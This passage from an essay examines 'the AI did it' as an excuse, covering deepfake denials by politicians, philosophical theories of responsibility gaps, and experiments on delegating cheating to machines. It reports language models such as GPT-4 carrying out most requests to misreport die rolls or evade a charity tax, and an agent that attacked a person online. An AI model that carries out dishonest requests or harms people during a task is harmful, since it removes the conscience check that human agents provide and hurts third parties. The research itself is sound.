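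To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show all participants the same current videos and compare a deepfake claim with silence, a plain denial and an apology. For now, the German result is good evidence that claiming a deepfake can work better than apologising, but only weak evidence that it works better than saying nothing.

### Denials in public life

In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement saying that opponents had used AI to make a leaked recording of him and two other men discussing the 2018 revolution and leading politicians. He said AI could now imitate even the dead. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most popular comments on the post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and two (1.9%) expressed belief in it.

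Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, inside jokes and local jargon, an objection that would be weaker today. Others already distrusted Ardol. The denial seems to have failed with this audience, though people who reply to a politician's post are not a cross-section of the public, and Mohamed left out comments with profanity. Commenters were also sceptical of a fake recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to plan attacks on civilians. They expressed distrust in 82.1% of comments, mostly because of who had posted the recording or what he said about it. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified involved AI.

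Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, made a more half-hearted denial. In August 2026 a surveillance camera recorded him going through a voter's mailbox while he was canvassing, according to *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026). His office confirmed to the news site TMZ that the video showed him. When a reporter later asked him about it, he said, "It might have been an AI video." As with the White House video, the politician's own staff had already undermined the suggestion.

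The clip in Goodwin's title is much harder to judge. In November 2025 a Reddit user posted 25 seconds of audio and identified the speaker as the Michigan state senator Jeremy Moss. The speaker says the whole purpose of his campaign is to secure American support for Israel. Few people heard the clip until July 2026, when Moss's opponent in a Democratic congressional primary shared it. Moss called it "manipulated and unsourced", and later said it was either stitched together or a complete fabrication.

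Hany Farid, the forensics expert who examined the White House video, found no evidence of AI generation or splicing, and the file's metadata suggested it was recorded on an iPhone. Another investigator, Henk van Ess, reported that a commercial detection tool did not flag the clip and that the voice company ElevenLabs said its software had not produced it. Neither analyst could authenticate the clip. They did not compare the voice biometrically with Moss's, and nobody has established who made the recording or what came before and after the excerpt.

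These findings make AI generation and splicing somewhat less likely, but they don't show that Moss said the words. His denial may also have been partly about the captions on one version of the clip. One political group had circulated that version, which drew at least 1.5 million views, and its captions attributed to the speaker a claim that isn't audible in it. Moss's Republican opponent, Ethan Baker, suggested that the denials might refer to the captions, though he also called on Moss to explain the comments. Moss's spokesperson did not answer when Goodwin asked whether Moss denied particular statements. Someone who calls a clip "fake" can mean that a machine produced the voice, that an editor rearranged the words, or that the caption is wrong, and an AI detector tests only the first.

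The denial also failed to stop the story from spreading. In August the streamer Hasan Piker showed his viewers a post quoting the clip. Leading Democrats rebuked him for his comments about American Jews, which also drew Michigan's Democratic candidate for the US Senate into the dispute.

### What happens when others disprove the denial

The little experimental evidence there is does not show that a politician caught lying ends up worse off than one who kept quiet. In one of Schiff and colleagues' transcript studies, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim of misinformation erased the support gained by making it, returning support to about the level that silence produced. If that held generally, politicians would have little to lose by lying, since they would keep the benefit whenever nobody checked and face no extra penalty when somebody did. But the gain in that study was only 0.08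 standard deviations, and the participants saw the scandal, the denial and the correction in quick succession. None of these experiments tracked a politician's support through weeks of hostile coverage or tested whether a second or third denial still works.

Other evidence about the event can also defeat a denial. Calling a recording AI-generated does not account for a witness who was in the room or an office that has confirmed the footage. When social media users wrongly called the Mel Gibson video fake, Lead Stories traced it to a podcast from the summer of 2025, so anyone still calling it fake would also have to explain the original broadcast. The experiments included no witnesses and few signs of a reputable source, which probably made denial more effective there than it would be for a well-documented event. The tactic should work best for a leaked clip of a private conversation, especially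 when everyone else present has a reason to stay silent.

### Honest victims

A real victim of a deepfake has to make the same denial as a liar. Schiff and colleagues point out that if viewers trust video too much to accept a false denial, they may also reject a true one, so there may be no "truth-teller's dividend". Even a denial that is believed may not protect the victim's reputation. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. One video made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol.

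Voters in Los Angeles have recently faced both problems. In October 2026, mayoral candidate Nithya Raman's campaign filed ethics complaints against a political fundraising group over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her (Seedorff, *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*, 2026). In early December, a 23-second clip appeared online in which a voice like Mayor Karen Bass's makes harmful remarks about immigrants. Bass called it a fake and a serious threat to public trust (MyNewsLA, *Bass Blasts `AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online*, 2026). The Raman case makes it easier to believe that somebody would fabricate such a clip, but it doesn't show that anyone did. Even if Bass's denial is true, it gives voters little basis for judging whether the clip is real until independent evidence emerges.

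## Is anyone responsible for what an AI system did?

A person who truthfully says "the AI did it" has identified what carried out the act, but not who is to blame for it. Some philosophers argue that sometimes nobody is, which they call a responsibility gap. If they are right, "the AI did it" can be a complete excuse.

Suppose Ruth, who runs an amateur choir, has been quarrelling with its pianist, Tom. He receives an email from her account calling him a talentless drunk, and Ruth blames an AI. She may have written the email herself and be lying. She may have asked a chatbot for something that would hurt Tom and sent the result. She may use a program that drafts her replies and have approved this one without reading it. Or she may have put an AI agent in charge of the choir's correspondence and learned of the email only when Tom complained.

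### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which begins with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. An operator knows from a manual or common knowledge how a device behaves in normal use. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and society bears the cost.

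Matthias argues that this arrangement does not work for learning machines, because their behaviour depends partly on what they encounter in use. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this failure. It also could not have removed all such failures in advance, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the delay.

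*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that the programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a system that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that the commanding officer is not responsible either, having had no control over the choice of target. He also rejects holding the machine responsible, because nobody could meaningfully punish it.

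Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system does something that nobody chose or predicted, no human had enough control or foresight.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame.

A gap requires more than this conclusion, since nobody is to blame for a flood either. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, reports a stricter definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists if something with at least minimal agency acts, nobody is responsible for the act, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. The email from Ruth's agent could fit this definition, because a human secretary who sent it would plainly be at fault.

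Neither Matthias nor Sparrow offered the argument as an excuse for people who use these machines. Sparrow holds that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, so he concludes that armies should not deploy weapons that make this impossible. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines, so it must change its moral practice and laws. An operator who expects a gap, deploys the system anyway and then cites the gap in their own defence reverses Sparrow's argument, which treats the gap as a reason not to deploy.

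Danaher (2016) argues that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish someone but find no one who deserves it. He calls this a *retribution gap*. Insurance could pay for the damage without closing this gap. An angry public might then punish someone who doesn't deserve it, such as the worker nearest the machine, whom Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

### Does blame require control?

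*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that a person can be responsible for harm without having control at the moment it happens. It describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but had known that one was possible, weighed the risk and chosen to drive. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car. They don't know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds can happen.

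Matthias and the chapter differ on what a person has to foresee. Matthias dismisses the point that engineers can predict a lift's performance statistically, because a statistic does not rule out a particular error. The chapter requires only that the person could foresee harm of that kind. Suppose Ruth's agent sends 50 emails a week, and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being insulting. She cannot know which one will go wrong, but the chance of at least one insult within a year is about 93%. If she knows this and lets the agent run unsupervised, she can hardly claim surprise. If nobody could have known that agents ever write insults, she could claim it, and the chapter accepts that a responsibility gap may exist when the consequences are unforeseeable.

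Both sides also appeal to child soldiers. Sparrow argues that a child soldier is too independent for an officer to control but too immature for punishment to be fitting, so no one is responsible when civilians die. The chapter expects most people to hold the officer responsible. This seems right, because the officer chose to arm someone who could not understand the moral weight of killing. Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for arming the child but not for each death that follows. In a footnote, Matthias similarly allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings even if it isn't responsible for the executive's missed meeting.

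Someone could therefore be fully responsible for the decision that made a particular harm possible while no one is responsible for the harm itself. In wartime, that distinction could determine whether anyone stands trial for the killings themselves. It matters less to Tom, who can resent Ruth for letting an unreliable program write to him, whether or not she chose the word "drunk".

Sparrow anticipated the argument that whoever decides to deploy a weapon is responsible for what it does. He writes that officers who order long-range artillery fire accept the risk that some shells will land off target, and are therefore responsible for those that do. He grants that the comparison fits existing autonomous weapons, but thinks it will fail once weapons really choose their own targets. Yet he says the nature of this choice must remain "somewhat mysterious", so a crucial step of his argument depends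 on an idea he leaves unexplained. Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that an army can already assign responsibility for autonomous weapons through its chain of command.

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, traces responsibility further back, to whoever starts the system. He imagines an automatic car factory that starts only when a person presses a button. The robots later find that a part is missing and redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that the robots didn't decide to adapt, because they were only running a program that allowed for adaptation. Yet he also says it may be too much to attribute the whole result to the person who pressed the button, who could neither foresee nor control the new design. The example shows that a human started the process, which Matthias never denied, but it doesn't settle how much that person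 should have expected.

### Could the machine take the blame?

Sparrow describes things people could do to a machine that look like punishment, such as docking its wages, restricting its movements or destroying it. He argues that these would count as punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy, and if people would owe it compensation should it turn out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a soldier's life at risk.

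*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* agrees that holding current systems responsible would be absurd, but does not rule out holding future ones responsible. The chapter imagines a scientist gradually replacing all of someone's neurons with chips that do the same job, and suggests that this makes it rash to dismiss the idea that a robot might one day feel pain. Feeling pain would not be enough to make a robot responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

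Even if a machine could deserve blame, its operator might still be to blame too. If Ruth persuaded her brother to insult Tom, her brother's guilt would not reduce hers. Whether machines can be to blame therefore matters less for judging excuses than it may seem. People who blame the AI still have to explain why they are not also to blame.

### Does a gap matter?

Peter Königs, another philosopher, accepts that gaps may arise but argues that they need not worry people much. He responds to the concern that people have no reason to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. He argues that a gap can plausibly arise only when the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Careless and malicious people remain blameworthy, so they still have a reason to behave better. *Responsibility Gaps* reports that he traces the supposed cases involving AI to reckless or malicious developers and users.

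In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Marc Champagne objected that this position contradicts itself. He argues that being able to hold people responsible is good, so being unable to do so is bad by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody would not be a calamity. This part of the dispute is mostly about the word "gap", since Königs had already answered that if the word implies a problem, he would say that there are no gaps.

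Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that it makes no sense to say a harm was "due to" someone's carelessness if a robot made its own choice, because even a company run by morally perfect people would have no say in what the robot did. This argument is too hasty, since an investigator can judge whether a company tested its robot properly without tracing any particular choice back to the company. Champagne himself thinks society can refrain from releasing such robots or demand beforehand that the people who release them answer for the results.

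Champagne also sets a very high standard for autonomy. He writes that only a robot with something like free will would create a responsibility gap, and that nobody has yet built one. If a manufacturer had some input into a particular deed, the robot was not autonomous in this sense. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent whose account attacked Scott Shambaugh, had told it to blog often and to answer comments itself. So although Champagne is one of the firmest defenders of the gap, his standard gives that operator no excuse.

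John Danaher has more recently argued that some gaps are welcome. *Responsibility Gaps* explains that he is concerned with tragic choices, in which even the right decision harms someone in a way that calls for a response. People can deny that such choices exist, make them and bear the burden, or delegate them to someone or something else. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. If a machine chooses, no doctor has to live with the choice, and the machine feels no anguish. Danaher thinks this can be better than finding a human to hold responsible.

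According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Danaher distinguishes five kinds of gap. There may be nobody to account publicly for a harm, take the blame for it, pay compensation for it, ensure that it is avoided, or take responsibility for it. Even if the hospital left nobody to blame, it could still publish its policy, explain it to the families and pay compensation. A person who wants to escape an awkward question does none of these things. Ruth did not face a tragic choice either, because she could have avoided insulting Tom without harming anyone.

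### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody is responsible for what a machine will do, a person might volunteer to be. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing accept responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, even if nothing else connects that person to the act. In return for this "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, the person receives the prestige of the office.

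*Responsibility Gaps* relays an objection to such proposals from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener. A commander who did something wrong is already to blame, so there was no gap to fill, and a promise cannot make it fair to blame a commander who did nothing wrong. This is a good objection to the idea that people can volunteer for guilt, but it does not apply to accountability. A commander can promise to explain what happened and to resign if it goes badly, and must keep that promise whether guilty or not. The promise also makes it harder to disown the machine later. Ruth cannot tell Tom to blame the software, for example, if she has already told the choir that she will answer for anything her agent sends.

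### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He means responsibility as *answerability*, the duty to give one's reasons to those one has harmed. In his view, a person is answerable, even if not at fault, if they caused or helped to cause a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care.

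When AI causes harm, many people may owe the victims an answer. Kiener imagines Carol, whose software makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who has fitted his car with efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. In fog, the software mistakes a brief gap for a clear road, and the car accelerates and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and testers, designers and regulators may too. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is "not to be cut up, like a pie". None of these people can escape it by pointing to the others.

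Victims cannot question everyone, and singling out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that people can help by stepping forward, because this gives others permission to hold them answerable.

Answerability in this sense is close to accountability, but it lacks the possible consequences that Bovens's definition requires, and it is different from blame. A critic could accept all of Kiener's examples and still say that nobody is to blame for the crash. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for what they have done, it is unclear why anyone would need blame as well, unless their answers reveal a fault. This reply may be enough for a rude email, but it is harder to accept for the bombing in Sparrow's example, where the families of the dead may want more than a sincere explanation, as Danaher's retribution gap suggests.

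Daniel Tigard, who denies that AI creates a gap, takes a similar approach. According to the survey *Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that practices such as asking people for their reasons can deal with some cases where there seems to be nobody to blame. The survey objects that filling one kind of gap may leave another open. For example, Tom could get a full explanation from Ruth and still have nobody to blame.

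### Many hands and the computer as scapegoat

People often say that nobody is responsible when they mean that nobody can work out who is. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. *Responsibility Gaps* includes the disaster among its possible examples of a gap, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that several people were responsible, but that it was hard to establish who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this difficulty the *problem of many hands*.

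Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, would replace the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. One covers cases where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and the other covers cases where the wrong people, or nobody, had control. This distinction is useful for judging excuses, because better records could show who is to blame only if someone is.

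In 1996, eight years before Matthias wrote about the responsibility gap, Nissenbaum warned that people could evade blame by using computers as scapegoats. As Cooper and colleagues explain, she took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for harms they cause through faulty conduct. She feared that in a society full of computers, too often nobody would take responsibility, either because people were truly puzzled about who was at fault or because they wanted to avoid blame.

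Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability. When many people work on a system, it is hard to see who caused a harm. Calling errors "bugs" presents them as unavoidable, so nobody asks whether someone was careless. Blaming the computer shifts attention from the people who should answer for the harm to something that is not a moral agent. Software companies also own and sell their products while refusing liability for them in their terms of service.

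A machine does not have to be autonomous to be a scapegoat. Blaming it works as long as listeners accept the explanation, even if the machine did exactly what its programmers intended. People can also deliberately obscure who is responsible, as MJ Rathbun's operator did by staying anonymous and switching between providers. Somebody may still be to blame even if outsiders lack the information to identify them.

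Matthias now also seems to give more weight to power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". Metaphysics would matter little to such people, since they could ignore even a clear rule about who is responsible.

### What the theories imply for Ruth's email

If Ruth wrote the email herself, she is to blame under all these theories. Matthias's argument does not apply, because no learning system did anything. Königs would see plain malice, and Kiener would say that she owes Tom an answer. Danaher's retribution gap does not arise, because Tom has a deserving target for his anger, though he may not know it. Ruth's lie makes the AI a scapegoat in exactly Nissenbaum's sense. The advance promise to accept responsibility that Champagne and Tonkens propose would add nothing.

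Ruth is also to blame if she asked a chatbot for something hurtful. She may not have foreseen the word "drunk", but she wanted an insult, saw what the chatbot produced and sent it. Under Kiener's theory, the chatbot's developers might also be answerable if they had an obligation to guard against this use, but Ruth would still be answerable. None of the other theories excuses her, because she intended the harm.

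If she approved the email unread, she neither intended to insult Tom nor knew that she was doing so. But she could have read it, so she had control. Her ignorance doesn't excuse her either. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this kind of ignorance to that of a driver who doesn't know that red lights mean stop. Königs's test gives the same result, because the harm came from carelessness, and Tigard and Kiener would both expect her to explain herself. Tom should blame her for being careless with him, though, which is less bad than being cruel. If she had to approve messages faster than anyone could read them, the blame might instead belong to whoever set the pace, because Matthias argues that humans cannot supervise a machine that works too quickly for them.

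The theories differ only on the email that an agent sent without her knowledge, and even there the verdict depends on how she behaved beforehand. In one version, she had tested the agent for a month, told it to send only rehearsal times and invoices, and never seen it be rude. In another, it had insulted a soprano the week before and she had left it running.

| Theory | Ruth took care | Ruth ignored the warning |
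|---|---|---|
| Matthias and Sparrow | Perhaps nobody is to blame for the insult | Ruth is to blame, because she could have foreseen it and stopped the agent |
| Responsibility traced to deployment | Ruth is to blame only if she should have foreseen such an email | Ruth is to blame |
| Tigard | Ruth can still give Tom her reasons, so there is no gap | Ruth is to blame and should explain herself |
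| Königs | Perhaps nobody is to blame, but this need not worry anyone much | Ruth is to blame for her carelessness |
| Champagne | There is no gap, because the agent lacks anything like free will | The same, and Ruth is to blame on ordinary grounds |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Ruth is responsible if she agreed to be beforehand | Ruth is responsible with or without an agreement |
| Danaher | Tom may want to punish someone and find nobody who deserves it | Ruth deserves the blame, so there is no retribution gap |
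| Kiener | Ruth owes Tom an answer, and the developers may too | The same, and her answer will reveal her fault |
| Nissenbaum | Ruth may owe an account even if she is not to blame | Ruth is using the agent as a scapegoat |

The argument for a gap can therefore excuse Ruth only if the agent really acted, she could not have controlled it, and she had no good reason to expect such an email. Even then, it excuses her only for the insult. Once Tom complains, she knows what the agent can do and is responsible for what she does next. Similarly, no version of the argument excuses MJ Rathbun's operator for leaving that agent running for six days after the attack on Shambaugh.

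Tom cannot tell which of these things happened. If Ruth wrote the email herself, her best lie is that a carefully tested agent sent it without her knowledge, because that is the only story in which any of these philosophers might say nobody is to blame.

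## Do people behave worse when an AI carries out the act?

Expecting to have an excuse can change how people act. If Ruth expects to be able to blame the choir's agent, she may watch it less closely, or give it vague instructions, hoping it will write what she would be ashamed to write herself. Experimenters have looked for this effect by giving people small chances to cheat or be selfish through a machine, building on older studies in which the go-between was another person.

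### Partners, ignorance and hired agents

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané proposed that people feel less responsible for an outcome when others share in it, a tendency called *diffusion of responsibility*. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, describe a later test by Forsyth and colleagues. Participants did a task in groups of two, four, six or eight and then divided 100 points of responsibility among the members. People in larger groups gave themselves fewer points. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since an even split gives each person 50 points in a pair and 12.5 in a group of eight.

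People also behave more selfishly when they can avoid knowing whom they hurt. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used "moral wiggle room" to mean uncertainty that lets someone act selfishly without having to face it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) explains their best-known experiment, in which one participant chose either to take $6 and leave a stranger $1 or to take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When the payoffs were visible, 74% chose the equal split.

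In another version, the chooser still got $6 or $5, but there was a 50% chance that the stranger's payoffs were reversed, in which case taking the $6 would not harm the stranger. One free click revealed which was true, but 44% of participants didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding in a double-blind experiment. Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that some people sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the consequences.

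Hiring someone else has a similar effect. In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who hired agents tended to choose the ones who gave least, so they could get a selfish result without ordering it.

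Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan predicted in *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (2021) that people would find it especially tempting to delegate unethical acts to AI. A person can set a goal and leave the method to an algorithm that few people understand, while the victims remain distant and abstract. For example, a marketer who asks an AI system to increase sales may never learn that the system is deceiving customers.

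### Cheating by dial

Four years later, the same three researchers and five colleagues tested the prediction in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). American participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents, whatever the die had shown. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple computer program report them, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

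| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

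The percentages were very similar in two studies. In the first, with 597 participants, those in the last three groups had to delegate. In the second, with 801, participants could report the rolls themselves instead, and the delegation figures cover only the roughly half who chose the program. People who choose to delegate might be less honest to begin with, which could help explain the second study's results but not the first's.

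Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. A participant who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to determine which numbers to change. The researchers say that the vaguer methods gave participants more plausible deniability about their intentions. Those methods can't have done much to hide evidence, because the rolls appeared on the screen and the participants' choices were the researchers' data. If deniability mattered, it probably mainly helped participants excuse the choice to themselves.

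Two of the results don't fit this explanation well. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected and vagueness cannot explain. Perhaps giving the act to a machine was enough to make some people cheat, or perhaps writing one set of rules in advance felt less like lying than entering false numbers one at a time. The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate when they could use training data or a dial, but about half delegated with each method, even though those who used the vaguer methods cheated more.

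### How much the dial result proves

The 15% figure is less striking given how the dial worked. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of being classed as honest. The training-data method had one honest option in three, and about half of the participants chose it. Participants probably didn't choose at random, but many may have seen a middle position as a reasonable compromise. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the false reports, but this check doesn't rule out a preference for the middle, because a middle position also inflates the total.

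A dial marked "maximize profit" may also imply that seeking profit is allowed. Researchers gave participants the dial, and a reasonable person might assume that every setting was legitimate. Köbis and colleagues got the same result when they changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". This makes it less likely that participants had misunderstood the word "accuracy", but profit was still an official option. Spiekermann's charitable reading of the wiggle-room experiment also applies here, since people may have believed that the rules were looser and not merely that they had a good excuse.

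The stakes were small. Every participant saw the same ten rolls, totaling 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and the most dishonest one earned 60. The extra money came from a research budget, and cheating had no identifiable victim. Cheating on die-roll tasks does predict some misconduct outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging on public transport, but the effect of a dial may not be equally large when a person risks a job or hurts a friend.

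The dial studies also didn't have anyone set a dial for a human delegate, so the results can't show whether people cheated more because the delegate was a machine or because they could give it a vague goal. Hamman and colleagues' participants acted selfishly through human agents, which suggests that the delegate may not need to be a machine.

### Giving instructions in words

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, once for a human agent and once for a machine. The participants then stated what they had wanted the agent to report for each roll.

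By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Human raters put the share at 40%, mostly because they classified more instructions as requests for partial cheating. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans, and the raters saw no difference either.

This result counts against the theory that vagueness encourages cheating, because ordinary language can be as vague as the dial. Some participants took advantage of that. Scientific American quotes one who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". But the rate of cheating stayed well below the rate with the dial. The dial presented maximizing profit as an option, on a scale with accuracy, while participants with a blank text box had to come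 up with the hint themselves. That difference may have mattered more than vagueness. The studies also differed in that participants in the third reported some rolls themselves and instructed both kinds of agent, and some may have wanted to be consistent.

Participants did treat humans and machines differently when they chose an agent by looking at its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. As in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, they could get what they wanted by selecting an agent instead of instructing one.

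### Machines that don't refuse

Human and machine delegates differed from each other far more than the people delegating to them did. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people and to a language model, GPT-4, without revealing whether the writer had intended them for a human or a machine. When the instructions asked for honesty, both nearly always complied. When they asked for full cheating, the model usually obeyed, while many people reported the true rolls instead. Those who refused gave up money, because they could earn up to 50 cents for matching what the writer wanted.

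Across this study and a later one on tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while machines carried out about 95% in the die-roll task. Dishonesty can therefore increase without anyone becoming more willing to ask for it. Of the 390 participants, 55 (about 14%) asked the machine to cheat fully. At that rate, 1,000 people would make about 140 such requests, of which human agents would carry out 35 to 56 and machines about 133. A human assistant's conscience acts as a check on the employer, and replacing the assistant with a machine removes that check unless the machine has a comparable one.

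The researchers then gave four models the 55 requests along with one of three warnings. A general warning mentioned fairness and integrity, a more specific one called inaccurate reporting of die rolls dishonest, and a prohibition stated that "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt (the background instructions a company can give a model) or at the end of the participant's message.

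Without a warning, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. With any of the warnings, GPT-4 refused most of the time. The other models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the participant's message. A dishonest user is unlikely to add such a line, but a company could have its software add it automatically. The company would also have to anticipate each kind of cheating, because the general warning had so little effect.

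GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models from 2024, and the researchers tested the warnings on the die-roll task in January 2025. Developers have since released several newer generations of models. The experiment shows that a widely used model could be much more likely than a person to comply with a request to cheat, but the percentages are weak evidence of how today's models would respond.

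### Tax evasion

In the fourth study, cheating reduced the money that went to a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross as a "tax". They declared it themselves and also wrote instructions for a human and for a machine to declare it. The researchers excluded 41 probable bots and 257 participants whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, which left 695 people in the analysis.

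This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. The difference was statistically significant, and Köbis and colleagues note that two percentage points would matter a great deal to a tax authority. But it was far smaller than the differences between the methods in the first two studies, and outside raters could not detect it in the wording of the instructions.

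The models again complied more often than people, but with only about 60% of requests for full evasion, compared with about 95% in the die-roll task. The researchers suggest that the models may have been more cautious because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong. The prohibition at the end of the user's message was again the most effective warning.

The tax study is closer to ordinary life, but its participants couldn't set a dial or choose training data. The largest effects therefore come from the task with the least obvious harm, and nobody has shown that a dial would lead 85% of people to take money from a charity.

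### Do people feel less responsible?

Köbis and colleagues infer what participants felt from how they behaved with each method. They asked people about guilt and responsibility at the end of the experiments, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. Behavior alone doesn't show whether a person turned the dial toward profit because it made them feel less guilty or because they never saw anything to feel guilty about.

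In 2016, Kirchkamp and Strobel had 399 people, mostly students, play a version of the game that Kuang and colleagues had used. The selfish option paid the chooser €12 and the recipient €2, while the fair one paid each €10. Some participants chose alone. Others chose with a human or computer partner, and the selfish option took effect only if both picked it. The computer picked it as often as a randomly selected human had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. Participants then rated, on scales from 0 to 100, their responsibility for the outcome and the guilt they would feel if the selfish option took effect.

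Participants with a human partner felt on average 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who chose alone. Those with a computer partner rated themselves about two points lower still, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The computer seems to have diluted responsibility about as much as a person did. Guilt was about five points lower with a human partner than alone and about four points lower with a computer, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The study could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of partner, since the data are compatible with a gap of around ten points in either direction.

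Selfish choices were most common among people with a human partner and least common among people who chose alone, but these differences were not significant either. Kuang and colleagues had found a much bigger effect: 65% of people with a human partner chose selfishly, compared with 26% of those who decided alone. However, their groups had about 20 choosers each, compared with about 61 in Kirchkamp and Strobel's study.

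The 2017 abstract of *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", but the abstracts of the 2018 paper and the journal version (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reported none. The abstracts may refer to different comparisons, because in the 2018 data perceived responsibility was clearly lower when people decided with another person than when they decided alone, but did not fall further when a computer replaced the other person.

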